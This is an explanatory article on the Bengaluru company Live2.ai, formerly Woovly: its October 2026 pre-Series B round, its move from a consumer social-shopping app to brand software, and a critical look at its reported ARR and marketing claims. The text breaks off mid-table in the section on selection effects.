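# Live2.ai and its Rs 130 crore funding round of October 2026

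## The funding round in brief and the terms needed to follow it

Live2.ai, called Woovly until 2024, is a software company in Bengaluru, India. It sells consumer brands tools for tracking what people post about them on social media and for selling products through some of those posts. In October 2026 it raised Rs 130 crore (a crore is ten million, so 1.3 billion rupees, or about $14 million) in a round led by the venture capital firm IvyCap Ventures. Part of that money went to early investors who sold shares in the round. According to *Sony Innovation Fund-backed Live2.ai raises pre-Series B round* (2026), from the Indian investment news outlet VCCircle, the company will spend the rest on AI agents, sales to large brands, cloud infrastructure and hiring.

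### How rounds get their names

A startup usually sells shares in rounds, months or years apart. The first, small rounds are called pre-seed and seed, and later ones are called Series A, Series B and so on. The letters refer to the new class of preference shares that a company typically issues in each round. These shares carry rights that ordinary shares lack, such as the right to be paid first if the company is sold at a low price. Investors also treat the letters as a rough measure of progress. They expect a Series A company to have a product that some customers pay for, and a Series B company to be selling it widely.

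"Pre-Series B" is a vaguer term. It usually means a company is raising money after its Series A and before a Series B it hopes to hold, but companies choose the label themselves. A company might choose it because the sum looks small for a Series B or because it wants to save that name for a bigger round at a higher price, and an outsider can't tell which from the label.

A "pre-" label doesn't fix a round's size either. IIM Bangalore's *Pre-series A funding*, a notice about startups the business school supports, reports that a dispute-resolution service named CADRE had raised $200,000 in a pre-Series A round that was still open. IIM Bangalore's *Mysa* reports a pre-Series A of $3.4 million for another startup, seventeen times as much. Marca Money reported that the retailer HomeEssentials raised Rs 70 crore in a round with the same label as Live2.ai's, a little over half of what Live2.ai raised.

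Rounds of similar size can also have different names. EconoTimes' *Three Indian AI Startups Raise $22.5 Million Across Funding Rounds* (2026) reports that the startup Oolka raised $14 million in a Series A. Lyzr, a New York firm that builds infrastructure for AI agents, raised $14.5 million in what it called a "Series A+", according to Bloomberg's *Agentic AI Startup Lyzr Raises Funds at $250 Million Valuation* (2026). VCCircle's *AI call assistant startup Equal raises Series B funding* (2026) reports a full Series B of $30 million. Live2.ai's round was therefore about the size of the first two rounds and about half the size of Equal's. That roughly fits the round's name, though three companies are too few to establish a norm.

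The label also does not indicate what the investors received. Marca Money, for example, described the startup DaveAI's pre-Series A round as a mix of equity and debt. Unlike shareholders, lenders expect repayment, so equal amounts of debt and equity are not equivalent.

### Shares, valuation and dilution

Shares sold in a funding round can be primary or secondary. Primary shares are new, and the company that issues them receives the money. Secondary shares already exist, and the money goes to whoever sells them.

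Xelpmoc Design and Tech, a small listed technology company that also owns shares in Live2.ai, approved a sale of the second kind, in which the startup receives no money. Its board agreed to transfer 11,782 shares in Mihup, a speech-software startup, to two venture funds, according to TipRanks' *Xelpmoc Design and Tech Limited Approves Partial Sale of Mihup Investment*. TipRanks' *Xelpmoc Design and Tech Approves Rs. 100 Million Stake Sale in Mihup* puts the amount at Rs 10 crore and says that Xelpmoc wanted the money for its own growth.

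A secondary sale is not necessarily a bad sign. Early backers may want cash after waiting most of a decade, and a new investor may want a bigger stake than the company is willing to create by issuing shares. Such sales are also common. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) put the global secondary market at $240 billion of transactions in 2025, up 48% from the year before. But the money from a secondary sale goes to the selling shareholders, so only the primary figure shows how much the company itself receives from a round.

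A hypothetical company has one million shares, of which the founders hold 600,000 and the early investors 400,000. A new investor and the existing shareholders agree that the company is worth Rs 400 crore before the investment. This pre-money valuation sets the price at Rs 4,000 a share. The new investor then spends Rs 150 crore, of which Rs 100 crore buys 250,000 new shares from the company and Rs 50 crore buys 125,000 existing shares from the early investors. The company now has Rs 100 crore more in cash, so its post-money valuation is Rs 500 crore, spread over 1.25 million shares.

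The founders sold no shares, but their stake fell from 60% to 48%, an effect called dilution. Dilution equals the primary money divided by the post-money valuation, here 100/500, so every existing holder's percentage shrinks by a fifth. On paper, the founders' stake is still worth Rs 240 crore, which is both 60% of Rs 400 crore and 48% of Rs 500 crore. But they give up some voting power and a share of the company's future value. The early investors' stake fell further, from 40% to 22%, because they also sold shares.

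The Rs 150 crore could have been split in other ways at the same price per share:

| How the Rs 150 crore divides | Company receives | Post-money valuation | Founders | Early investors | New investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All primary | Rs 150 crore | Rs 550 crore | 43.6% | 29.1% | 27.3% |
| Rs 100 crore primary, Rs 50 crore secondary | Rs 100 crore | Rs 500 crore | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| All secondary | Nothing | Rs 400 crore | 60% | 2.5% | 37.5% |

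All three would make the same headline. (The example is tidier than life in one respect: buyers often pay less for old shares than for new ones, since the old ones tend to carry weaker rights.)

Calculating an investor's stake in a real company requires knowing whether the quoted valuation is pre-money or post-money. Lyzr's $14.5 million at $250 million would have bought 5.8% of the company if the valuation was post-money and all the shares were new. Xelpmoc (2025) told investors on a call that Zoop.Money, a property-loan startup, was raising Rs 8 crore at a valuation of Rs 80 crore. That is 10% of the company if the valuation is post-money and about 9% if it is pre-money. The difference grows as the round gets larger relative to the company. For Live2.ai, VCCircle gives neither a valuation nor the split between primary and secondary shares, so the investors' stake cannot be calculated.

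### Subscriptions, ARR and EBITDA

Live2.ai sells software as a service, or SaaS. Customers pay a regular fee for access to a system that the seller runs and updates, instead of buying a copy of the program. The fee usually depends on use, which for social media software might be measured by the number of staff accounts, brand names tracked or video views. Xelpmoc gave the example of its own software for retirement communities, for which operators pay per apartment per month on contracts that typically last a year or two.

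The appeal for investors is that each additional customer costs little to serve and may pay for years. The main weakness is churn, the rate at which customers leave. A firm that loses 5% of its customers each month keeps about 54% of them after a year and has to replace the rest before it can grow.

Subscription firms often report annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions active at a given moment. A glossary on the brokerage site Webull defines it in nearly the same way. ARR is a rate, so it can differ a good deal from the revenue a firm earns over a year. Suppose 50 brands pay $1,000 a month all year and 50 more sign up at the same price on December 1. On December 31 the ARR is $1.2 million, but revenue for the year is $650,000.

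ARR also leaves out churn, and companies differ over what they count. "Contracted ARR", the measure Xelpmoc used for Mihup, normally includes customers who have signed but whose service has not started and who may not yet be paying. The shopping-software company Rezolve Ai shows how far ARR can exceed sales. It announced more than $70 million of ARR in June 2025, though it had started generating revenue only earlier that year, according to *Rezolve Ai reports $70 million in annual recurring revenue* (2025). According to a transcript on Fintool, the company set a target of $500 million for 2026 after its half-year results and described most of it as contracted recurring revenue.

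Live2.ai's own ARR figures need the same care. In November 2025 Xelpmoc put the ARR at $3.2 million from 245 brands, or about $13,000 a brand per year. Multibagg AI, a site that summarises company disclosures, gives $1.1 million, based on Xelpmoc's disclosures for the financial year that ended in March 2026. The lower figure is second-hand. Live2.ai may have lost customers or begun to count more strictly, or one of the figures may be wrong.

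EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, is a rough measure of whether the daily business brings in more than it costs. Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of a long-lived asset over several years. Leaving them out can make a software firm in particular look more profitable, because if the firm treats its programmers' wages as the cost of building an asset, those wages appear in the accounts as amortisation and don't reduce EBITDA.

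"Adjusted" EBITDA leaves out further items that management selects. For example, Xelpmoc reported an adjusted operating EBITDA loss of 16.1 million rupees for the quarter to September 2025 and a net loss of 19.3 million, and attributed 2.5 million of the net loss to staff share options.

On the same call, Xelpmoc's finance chief described Live2.ai as "EBITDA positive" but gave no amount or period, so the surplus could be very small. He had just described Live2.ai as one of two businesses inside Woovly, the other being an online marketplace, and it is unclear whether his claim accounts for the marketplace's costs.

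### What the software does

A handful of terms cover most of Live2.ai's products. An invented cosmetics brand with a new lipstick can illustrate them.

Social listening means collecting and analysing public posts and reviews that mention a brand, its rivals or its market. The cosmetics brand might learn from a few hundred posts in one week that the lipstick dries people's lips, long before the complaints reach its shops.

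User-generated content (UGC) is the posts, videos and reviews that customers or creators make, as opposed to the brand's own advertising. If a customer posts a video on Instagram of herself trying on a brand's products, the video remains hers, and the brand needs her permission to use it in marketing. Marketers call content with that permission "rights-cleared".

A shoppable video has links that viewers can use to buy products. For example, a brand can, with permission, put a customer's clip on its website, where a visitor can tap the makeup shade the customer is wearing to add it to a basket. Shoppable video is one form of social commerce, which means selling through social media posts, videos or conversations.

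An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps, uses tools and takes actions toward a goal. An agent assigned to look after the lipstick's reputation might detect a burst of complaints about broken caps, check which batch they concern, draft a reply and hold it until a manager approves.

Older software could do some of this with fixed rules, such as sending an email whenever complaints doubled. In an agent, the model chooses the steps, so it can handle cases that no rule covers. It can also get them wrong, in public and under the brand's name. Buyers therefore need to know much about what an agent is allowed to do without a person's approval.

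### Where the figures come from

Public information about Live2.ai comes mainly from three kinds of source, and none is disinterested.

The first is the trade press. VCCircle attributes the plans for the money to a company statement and quotes the chief executive at length. The outlet sells subscriptions, research and events to people who work in investment, and it depends on companies and funds for early news of deals. That doesn't make the report wrong, and the reporter did note that Live2.ai had not disclosed how the round was split between primary and secondary, which a press release would have had little reason to stress.

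Live2.ai's website is the best guide to what the company offers and how it wants buyers to see the company. Because the site is meant to attract customers and staff, it is weak evidence of how well the products work or how many people use them. A claim that appears both there and in a trade report based on a company statement still comes from only one source, the company.

Xelpmoc is the most useful of the three for numbers, and its interest is the easiest to measure, because good news about Live2.ai supports the value of its startup holdings. Xelpmoc (2026) valued those holdings at 726.8 million rupees on March 31, 2026, up from 631.8 million a year earlier. Its sales were far smaller, at 7.6 million rupees in the quarter to September 2025.

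As a listed company, though, Xelpmoc has duties that Live2.ai does not. It must send its unaudited quarterly results to the stock exchanges under the securities regulator's disclosure rules, and its *Outcome of the Board Meeting* (2026) is a typical filing. The annual results come with an independent auditor's report, as in the May filing by Xelpmoc (2026). The auditor's opinion covers Xelpmoc's accounts but not a director's remarks on a call about a startup's ARR or number of customers, and most of the published figures for Live2.ai's business come from such remarks.

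## Woovly as a consumer app, 2017 to 2023

Woovly began as a website for bucket lists. Users listed trips and adventures they wanted to go on, met others with the same wishes and posted videos of what they had done. According to Inc42's *Social Discovery Platform Woovly Bags $2.5 Mn Funding*, some of the site's revenue came from product placement.

Woovly's larger plan was to sell the adventures shown in its users' videos. In *Meet Neha Suyal, Co-founder of Woovly* (Mathur, 2023), Suyal said that rafting firms and other small operators were giving up as much as half their price to "service providers", presumably the agents who found them customers. If users tagged the operator in their videos, viewers could go to it directly. In TechStory's *Social discovery platform Woovly raises $2.5 mn*, her co-founder J Venkat said the next step was to let local operators sign up as merchants, with Woovly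 handling their bookings.

### Founders and founding dates

Suyal, a computer engineer, left HP in 2015 for an entrepreneurship course at Stanford, where she met Venkat. In *Building India's Leading Social Commerce Platform* (Suyal, 2022), she says she then spent about two years at Quess Corp, which she calls Venkat's earlier venture.

Published founding dates range from 2017 to 2024, and each matches a different event. The founders registered Woovly India Private Limited on July 18, 2017, according to Paperli's *WOOVLY INDIA PRIVATE LIMITED* (2025), a page of company-registry data. TechStory reports that the site formally launched in February 2019. Suyal also dates the founding to 2019 and says that Venkat joined her that year. But the registry lists him as a director from the day the company was registered, so she may mean that he started working there full-time in 2019.

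The 2020 founding date appears in reports from 2023, such as Indian Startup News' *Social commerce platform Woovly raises funding led by Sony Innovation Fund*, and matches the relaunch as a shopping app. TrustList's *Live2.ai raises Rs 130 crore to sell AI social agents* gives 2024, the year VCCircle says Woovly changed its business and its name. The founders had been working on the business for nine years when they raised the $14 million, but the 2024 date makes Live2.ai look like a two-year-old startup.

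The list of founders has also changed. Hithendra Karadathodi Ramachandran is the third director in the registry and is described as a co-founder in the 2019 reports. In 2026 VCCircle named Yash Arora, the chief technology officer, as the third founder and left Hithendra out.

### The 2019 round and Xelpmoc's shares

In 2019 Woovly raised $2.5 million, then about Rs 17.69 crore, in a pre-Series A round. Duane Park, an investment firm set up by Anurag Bhargava of India Equity Partners, led the round. According to VCCircle, existing investors Xelpmoc and SOSV, an American venture capital firm, also took part. SOSV had already invested $350,000 through MOX, its accelerator for mobile apps.

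Reports are inconsistent even about this small round. TechStory called it a second seed round. Inc42 put the total raised to date at $2.6 million, although the two sums it reported add up to $2.85 million.

Xelpmoc had instead got its shares through a model it calls "Tech for Equity", in which it builds a young company's technology, or advises on it, and takes shares as payment. Its finance chief, Srinivas Koora, told an investor on Xelpmoc Design and Tech's *Q4 and FY '25 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that Xelpmoc and the startup agree on a monthly rate per worker and a number of hours, and that the resulting bill becomes either shares or a sum the startup owes.

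Suppose Xelpmoc and a startup agree on 50 months of engineers' time at Rs 1 lakh (Rs 100,000) a month, or Rs 50 lakh in total. If they value the startup at Rs 4.5 crore before the work, Xelpmoc can take 10% of the company instead of the cash. This saves the startup money when it has the least, though it gives up shares when their price is lowest. Xelpmoc still has to pay its engineers and may wait years for a buyer for its stake. Koora put the success rate of startups at 10% to 12%, and Xelpmoc aims to sell its stakes after about seven years.

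Xelpmoc started working with Woovly in 2018 and became a shareholder in 2019. According to the annual report from Xelpmoc Design and Tech (2020), it held 13.74% of Woovly in March 2020 at a cost of Rs 5.72 lakh. At that price the whole company would have cost about Rs 42 lakh, or less than $60,000, though the recorded cost may not reflect the full value of the work. (Xelpmoc already valued the stake at Rs 3.75 crore.)

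In return for its shares in Woovly, Xelpmoc built software that summarised long texts and identified names and places in sentences. This suited a site full of travel tips, but it was less obviously useful for what Woovly did next, which depended on recognising clothes in pictures.

### The relaunch as a shopping app

Suyal says Woovly had just passed a million users when the pandemic stopped travel in early 2020. Her team had noticed that people who filmed their adventures also talked about what they were wearing, so the team invited users to tag their favourite brands. She told Mathur that some users tagged more than 25 in a single picture or video.

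The company announced the new app in October 2020. Lokmat Times' *Introducing Woovly 2.0* (2020), a company press release that the newspaper ran unedited, describes how it worked. When a user posted a photo or video of an outfit, image-recognition software identified the clothes and accessories, which reduced manual tagging. Other users could tap a tag to reach the brand and find out where to buy the item. The user who posted the outfit earned "Social Credits", loyalty points with the brands she was wearing. Woovly recorded the clicks and could learn from them which posts interested shoppers.

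The design soon moved closer to an ordinary online shop. An undated NFAPost report, probably from 2021 or early 2022, describes users buying from brand stores inside the app. Creators could now earn money as well as points. In *Indian social commerce industry to see 71.5% growth*, a 2022 Adgully interview, Suyal said that they received a fee for every sale that started from one of their videos. Woovly took a commission from the brand on each sale and also charged brands for partnerships that matched them with suitable creators.

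Woovly went to colleges to find those creators cheaply. Suyal says it signed up 10,000 students through the job-placement offices of 1,000 colleges, and that they brought in their own followers. Most were small ("micro" or "nano") influencers. Woovly looked for people with around 15,000 to 20,000 followers, too few to attract much work from big brands.

### What became of the 2020 targets

The October 2020 press release claimed 2.6 million users, more than 200,000 posts with brand tags and annualised revenue of Rs 6 crore. That is about one tagged post for every 13 users. Since the site had a million users before it sold any clothes, many of the 2.6 million may have signed up for the adventures and never tagged anything.

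Woovly also had just over 30 partners among direct-to-consumer brands, which sell mainly through their own websites, and wanted at least 500 by March 2021. It missed that target by a wide margin. About a year after the deadline it claimed a little more than 220, according to Inc42's *Social Commerce Startup Woovly In Talks To Raise $5 Mn Funding* (2022). An undated company profile, Wellfound's *Woovly, Shop Socially*, gives 325. (The press release mentions Nike and Zara too, but these seem to be brands that users tagged, and tagging takes no agreement with the brand.)

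Revenue is harder to follow because the company switched between measures. The Rs 6 crore was a run rate, which usually means a recent month's figure multiplied by twelve, so it suggests about Rs 50 lakh a month. In the NFAPost report, Venkat claimed $2 million of ARR within six months of starting to sell goods. NFAPost expanded ARR as "Accounting Rate of Return", which is a percentage, so he presumably meant annual recurring revenue. That measure is normally used for subscriptions, which Woovly didn't sell.

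According to Wellfound's profile, Woovly was selling goods through the app at a rate of $10.3 million a year and earning net revenue at a rate of $1.4 million a year, about 14% of sales. The rest went to the brands and other costs of the sale. It is unclear whether the 2020 figure of Rs 6 crore measured total sales or net revenue.

The next target, Rs 100 crore of ARR by September 2022, is ambiguous in the same way. Woovly came fairly close if ARR meant the value of goods sold, which was $10.3 million (roughly Rs 80 crore), but reached about a ninth of the target if it meant the company's own revenue.

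A growth claim from 2022 appears to have been reused in 2023. In May 2022 Suyal wrote that the user base had grown 600% in the 18 months after the change of business. In November 2023 several outlets reported growth of 600% "over the past 18 months". Growth of 600% is a sevenfold rise, and a rise from one million users to seven million fits the 7 million registered users in Wellfound's profile. A second sevenfold rise would have taken Woovly to about 49 million users, and no source gives a number near that.

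### Beauty products, smaller cities and Sony

By 2022 Woovly was aiming at smaller Indian cities, which businesses class as Tiers 2 to 4, below the biggest metropolitan areas in Tier 1. Suyal told Mathur that people there had money to spend but seldom came across new brands. She said some might struggle with a 200- or 300-word written description but would understand a video by someone who spoke their language.

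The range of goods narrowed at about the same time. The 2020 app focused mainly on fashion but also covered beauty, lifestyle and do-it-yourself projects. By late 2023 Woovly mainly sold beauty and personal care products, and Inc42's *Social Commerce Startup Woovly Raises Fresh Capital To Enter New Lifestyle Verticals* lists fashion among the categories the company planned to enter.

Woovly was slow to raise money. NFAPost reported that it had raised $3.6 million in total, from investors including Anthill Ventures, ViNners and Sana Ventures, and was seeking a $10 million Series A. New shares should have diluted Xelpmoc's stake, but the annual report from Xelpmoc Design and Tech (2022) lists it as 13.74%, the same as two years before. The extra money may have arrived later, or Xelpmoc may have repeated an old figure. In early 2022, Inc42's sources expected Woovly to raise $5 million from a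 group including the logistics company Shiprocket, and then a $20 million Series A by May. Woovly declined to comment, and Shiprocket is not among the investors named in the next round.

*Woovly Secures Funding From Sony Innovation Fund, SOSV, RTAF And ViNners* (Shanthi, 2023) made that round public on November 27, 2023. The company did not disclose the amount. The reports don't call it a Series A, although the 2026 round was labelled "pre-Series B". VCCircle described the 2019 round as the last one publicly reported before 2026, which is wrong unless it meant the last round with a published amount.

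Shanthi reports that Gen Tsuchikawa, who runs Sony's venture arm, explained Sony's investment by praising Woovly's mix of video and shopping and saying it was well placed to benefit from the growth of online retail in India. Within about a year, Woovly had changed its name and was selling software to brands.

### Why the app was hard to make pay

Forecasts for Indian social commerce varied widely and were a poor guide to what one app could earn. The October 2020 press release cited research that put the market at $100 billion by 2025, while Inc42 reported a Bain & Company forecast of $20 billion for the same year. In 2022, Suyal's stated aim was to win 15% of a $100 billion market within five years. That share would be $15 billion, about 1,500 times the sales listed in Wellfound's profile.

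The trouble starts with the single order. Many Indian parcels come back undelivered, and Sacra puts the average at 20% to 25% for most shipping providers. Suppose Woovly sends out 100 parcels worth Rs 500 each and keeps 14%, or Rs 70, on those that arrive. If 25 come back, it earns Rs 5,250. If it also has to pay Rs 50 each way for the failed deliveries, it has Rs 2,750 left, or Rs 27.50 a parcel. A customer who cost Rs 200 in advertising would have to order eight times before Woovly got its money back. (The shipping and advertising costs are invented. A marketplace can also make the brands pay for returns, but then the brands have less reason to sell there.)

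Suyal answered that Woovly barely advertised. She wrote in 2022 that 72% of its users had come by word of mouth, and she told Adgully that it spent nothing on making videos because creators made them. But creators wanted to be paid, and their fees had to come out of the same thin margin. Suyal hoped the average creator would earn at least Rs 12,000 a month through the app by the end of 2022. At that rate, the 30,000 creators cited in Wellfound's profile would together earn Rs 432 crore a year, more than five times the value of everything the app sold.

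The company claimed a positive contribution margin, meaning that revenue exceeded the costs that rise with each order. Its Wellfound profile lists the margin as 49%, apparently of net revenue, which would leave about $690,000 a year for salaries and everything else. The profile also lists 51 to 200 staff. At an average salary of Rs 8 lakh, the middle of the range the company advertised for a software tester, 51 people would cost about $500,000 a year and 200 would cost $2 million. So the app might have broken even with about 51 staff, but perhaps not if the 49% excludes marketing costs.

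Comparable companies had far more money than Woovly. Entrackr described several funded apps that combined shopping with video or social contacts, including BulBul, SimSim and WMall. Trell, which Inc42 named as a direct rival, raised $45 million in one round in 2021, and Google's YouTube bought SimSim that year. Amazon, Flipkart and Myntra sold many of the same kinds of goods, and Myntra added its own short product videos in June 2023.

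Meesho, the biggest success of the group, moved away from social selling. It started by helping women run small businesses from home and became a general low-cost marketplace, according to Peak XV's *Meesho*. Peak XV, an investor in Meesho, recalls an Indian market of "heavy discounting, high burn" when it first backed the company. Peak XV has reason to emphasize the difficulties Meesho overcame, but EY's *How social commerce is helping India move from interaction to transaction* also names poor logistics and uneven product quality as obstacles. These accounts suggest that a marketplace needed either enormous volume or a lot of capital, neither of which Woovly had, though they don't prove that its rivals lost money on each sale.

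Shoppers also had little need for a separate product-video app when they could watch such videos on Instagram, so Woovly had to draw them away from Instagram before it could sell to them. A survey by the research firm GWI, cited in Inc42's report on the Sony round, attributed 33% of beauty purchases and 39% of fashion purchases among Indian online shoppers to Instagram's short videos.

The founders may have left consumer shopping for these reasons, but this is an inference. Suyal came closest to saying so in April 2023, when she called the cost of winning customers the main hurdle in online retail, but she was describing a problem that she said Woovly solved for brands. VCCircle gives no reason for the change of business in 2024. The marketplace may also have kept running after the company dropped the Woovly name, since Xelpmoc Design and Tech still mentioned it in 2025.

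## From shoppable video to a software business, 2023 to mid-2025

Live2.ai's first product moved Woovly's mix of video and shopping from Woovly's own app to brands' websites. A brand could add shoppable videos, a wall of customers' posts and live broadcasts to its site, and sell to people already visiting it. Woovly no longer had to find the shoppers, and it charged the brand for the software whether or not anyone bought.

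The product became available on Shopify, which businesses use to run online shops, on February 15, 2024, according to its app listing, *Live2.ai ‑ Shoppable Videos*. That was 80 days after the reports of Sony's investment. Woovly had probably started on the software before those reports, although they described it as a shopping app.

### One video from upload to sale

Suppose the invented cosmetics brand has a customer's clip of its new lipstick and her permission to use it. An employee uploads the clip or imports it from a social media account. Live2.ai then delivers it from servers in many places, so it starts quickly wherever the shopper is.

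Next, the employee tags the lipstick. The Shopify app can read the shop's product list, so a tag can point to the lipstick's entry, with its current price and shades. This is easier than what Woovly attempted in 2020, when its software had to identify from a picture what a stranger was wearing.

Then the employee decides where the clip will appear. *Shoppable Videos*, a product page on Live2.ai's website from 2024, lists several layouts, including a grid, a carousel and a small floating video that keeps playing while the shopper browses. The app has permission to change the shop's theme, the template that controls how its pages look, so the brand doesn't need a programmer.

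A shopper taps the lipstick in the video, picks a shade and adds it to her basket. Live2.ai advertises this as buying directly from the video. But on Shopify she presumably pays at the shop's ordinary checkout, because the app has permission to view orders but not create them.

The last step is attribution, which means deciding what led to the sale. The app can add pixels, small pieces of code that report what visitors do, and can see the details of every order from the past 60 days. So it can connect a view on Monday with an order on Thursday, as long as the shopper uses the same browser and keeps the cookie that identifies her.

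Whether the video gets credit for that order depends on the rule. Say the shopper watched three seconds of the clip on Monday, clicked a Google ad on Thursday and bought the lipstick. If only a tap on the video counts, the video gets no credit. If any view in the past week counts, it gets full credit, and Google may claim the same sale. The brand can't learn from either rule whether she would have bought the lipstick anyway.

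### The wall, live broadcasts and television

The "social wall" shows a collection of posts, usually from customers, that visitors can shop from. It gives a brand a steady supply of material without a film crew, but someone has to choose the posts and get permission for each one.

In a live broadcast, a presenter shows products while viewers ask questions, answer polls and buy. Live2.ai also offered simulcasting, which sends one broadcast to several platforms at once. This widens the audience but makes sales harder to attribute, because a viewer on another platform may reach the shop later by another route. Another format, branching video, lets viewers choose what comes next. The cosmetics brand might ask whether they want a matte or a glossy finish and then play the matching clip.

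The most ambitious extension was for television. On Xelpmoc's investor call of November 14, 2024, Koora, its finance chief, said that Samsung had launched live2shop.tv at IFA, a large electronics fair in Berlin. The product let viewers buy from the television screen while they watched. AlphaStreet's *Xelpmoc Design and Tech Ltd (XELPMOC) Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records him saying it was ready to reach more than 153 million homes. That number can only describe homes where the product might become available, since the whole company then had ARR of $1.3 million.

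When Koora described Live2.ai to investors the following June, he named two core products, according to Xelpmoc Design and Tech. They were the social wall and a tool for publishing social media posts and reporting on how they did. He didn't mention television. The publishing tool works on social media rather than in the brand's shop, which makes it an early step toward the agent platform of 2026.

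### When Woovly became Live2.ai

The Shopify launch fits the 2024 date that VCCircle gives for the change of business and name, but the old business continued. On June 2, 2025, Xelpmoc Design and Tech still described Woovly as running both a video marketplace for lifestyle products and the Live2.ai software business.

The November 2024 call partly reconciles the two accounts. When an investor asked about the marketplace, Xelpmoc's chief executive, Sandipan Chattopadhyay, said it was "going on as usual". He said the two businesses were running in parallel, but Woovly's managers were concentrating on the software because its revenue was growing faster. This is the clearest explanation on record for the change of direction, but it comes from a shareholder and does not establish how much the marketplace's thin margins influenced the decision.

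The 2024 "pivot" therefore changed what the managers worked on, but the company kept its legal name and used the new one as a brand. *Shoppable Videos* carries a 2024 copyright notice for Woovly India Pvt Ltd, and Xelpmoc's *Annual Report for the financial year 2024-25* (2025) lists Xelpmoc's holding in the company under the same name. The annual report, sent to shareholders in September 2025, describes Woovly only as "an e-commerce platform driven by social commerce" and marks it as live.

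It is unclear how much the marketplace was selling by then. Koora described it in almost the same words on calls in June 2025, November 2025 and June 2026, and he gave no sales figure on any of them. His description doesn't show that the marketplace was still selling much, because a company can keep an old app running for years at little cost and a shareholder can keep repeating an old description of it.

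### What $2.4 million from 280 brands means

On the June 2025 call, Koora said that Live2.ai had ARR of $2.4 million, that 280 brands were using it and that it was EBITDA positive. He named Henkel, Shiseido, L'Oréal, Samsonite, Titan, Decathlon and Diageo among its clients.

The claim about EBITDA is plausible. Even 200 staff, the highest headcount Woovly had previously listed, would cost about $2 million a year at the salary assumed earlier, which would leave a little for servers and sales.

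Dividing $2.4 million by 280 gives about $8,600 a brand per year. The prices on Shopify are mostly far lower:

| Plan | Monthly price | Video views included | Each further 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Free | 1,000 | – |
| Starter | $39 | 10,000 | $6 |
| Growth | $99 | 100,000 | $5 |
| Scale/Enterprise | $399 | 500,000 | $4 |

The top plan costs only $4,788 a year before charges for extra views. A brand on that plan would need about 579,000 views a month for its bill to reach the average. Few small shops get that many views, so much of the revenue probably comes from large companies with contracts negotiated outside Shopify.

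An average can hide this kind of imbalance. Suppose 10 large companies pay $100,000 a year each, 70 medium-sized ones pay $12,000 and 200 small shops pay $2,800. That also makes 280 brands and $2.4 million, but the typical customer pays about a third of the average, and the 10 largest supply 42% of the revenue. Live2.ai would lose $200,000 a year if two of the large companies left, slightly more than if 70 small shops did.

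The number of brands is uncertain too. Koora spoke of brands "utilizing the platform", which might include shops on the free plan. If 80 of the 280 paid nothing, the other 200 paid $12,000 on average. A group such as L'Oréal sells under dozens of brand names, so one customer could be counted several times.

### The figures after June 2025

Xelpmoc has updated the numbers twice since then, in its *Q2 & H1 FY '26 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) and its *Q4 & FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). With the figure from November 2024, they make a short series:

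| Date of call | ARR | Brands | ARR per brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 14, 2024 | $1.3 million | not given | – |
| June 2, 2025 | $2.4 million | 280 | $8,600 |
| November 14, 2025 | $3.2 million | 245 | $13,100 |
| June 1, 2026 | $4.1 million | 245 | $16,700 |

Multibagg AI gave $1.1 million instead of $4.1 million for the same financial year. The transcript is the better source, and the lower figure is probably a copying error.

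ARR rose 71% between June 2025 and June 2026 while the number of brands fell by an eighth. Live2.ai may have lost small shops and sold more to big companies, which would suit its later plans. In the invented example above, losing 35 small shops would reduce revenue by only 4%. But Xelpmoc gave a count of exactly 245 brands on two calls more than six months apart, which looks suspicious. If it repeated an old number in 2026, the last average in the table is wrong.

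The starting figure of $1.3 million is also uncertain. Koora gave it for Woovly as a whole, and it is close to the $1.4 million in net revenue that Woovly's old Wellfound profile listed for the shopping app. If the $1.3 million included some marketplace income, the software started from a lower base and grew faster than the table suggests.

None of the four figures is independent of the company. According to AlphaStreet, Chattopadhyay told investors in 2024 that Xelpmoc shares only information that its startups provide or that is already public.

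The price of Live2.ai's shares is a rough check on its reported ARR, because a buyer risks money on it. Xelpmoc valued its Woovly stake at Rs 15.2 crore in March 2024 and Rs 17.9 crore a year later. A Reuters item on Zerodha's *Xelpmoc Design &Tech* reports that Xelpmoc's board approved a sale of its investment in Woovly for Rs 14.58 crore. The item is dated September 11, most likely in 2026, since Xelpmoc was still presenting Woovly as one of its startups in June of that year. If the sale covered the whole stake, the price was 19% below the March 2025 valuation, even though reported ARR had risen by more than two-thirds since then. This suggests that the buyer was less impressed by the growth than one would expect from the figures alone, but it doesn't show that the ARR was wrong, because sellers of existing shares often accept a discount.

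The June 2026 update may not be the latest either, because Screener's *Xelpmoc Design and Tech Ltd* lists the transcript of another call, filed on November 17, 2026, after the funding round.

### The marketing claims

In its early marketing, Live2.ai made much larger claims for its product than Xelpmoc did for the business. It said brands using the product had seen 140 times the engagement, 10 times the time spent and 7 times as many add-to-cart actions. It also claimed a 1,932% increase in "product discovery" for one unnamed consumer brand, and five times the click-through rate and 48% more engagement for an unnamed manufacturer.

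None of these claims came with a baseline, a time period or a control group. A 1,932% increase means about 20 times as many, which could be a rise from 25 product views to 508 or from 25,000 to 508,000. "Product discovery" might also count every product that appears in a video. In that case, a page that went from showing one product to showing 20 would record nearly the advertised increase, even if no one bought anything.

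The engagement claims are hard to reconcile. A 48% increase is plausible for a good new website feature, but engagement could rise to 140 times its old level only if there was almost none before, or if the company was counting something new, such as taps on a video that didn't previously exist.

The claim of seven times as many add-to-cart actions makes more sense as a comparison between people who watched a video and people who didn't, which is badly misleading, than as a result for a whole shop. If add-to-cart actions rose sevenfold across a shop and orders rose in step, a brand with sales of $1 million a year would soon have sales of $7 million. Software that could do this would be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to such a brand, but Live2.ai's average customer was paying about $8,600.

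Customer reviews are inconclusive. *Live2.ai ‑ Shoppable Videos* has 13 reviews on Shopify, with an average of 4.8 stars out of 5. Shop owners praise the ease of use and the support staff. One, Swisse India, reports a "significant boost" in clicks and sales but gives no numbers. Four of the five displayed reviews date from the same three days in August 2024, so Live2.ai may have asked satisfied customers to write them.

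### Why viewers buy more even if the video does nothing

Shoppers choose whether to watch a video, and those who already want the product are more likely to watch. Researchers call this a selection effect.

Imagine a shop with 10,000 visitors in a month. Of these, 1,000 are keen, and 40% of them add something to their basket. The other 9,000 are only looking around, and 2% of them do. The shop puts up a video that has no effect on anybody. Most of the keen visitors watch it, and most of the others ignore it:

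| Visitors | Number | Add to basket | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen, watched | 800 | 320 | 40% |
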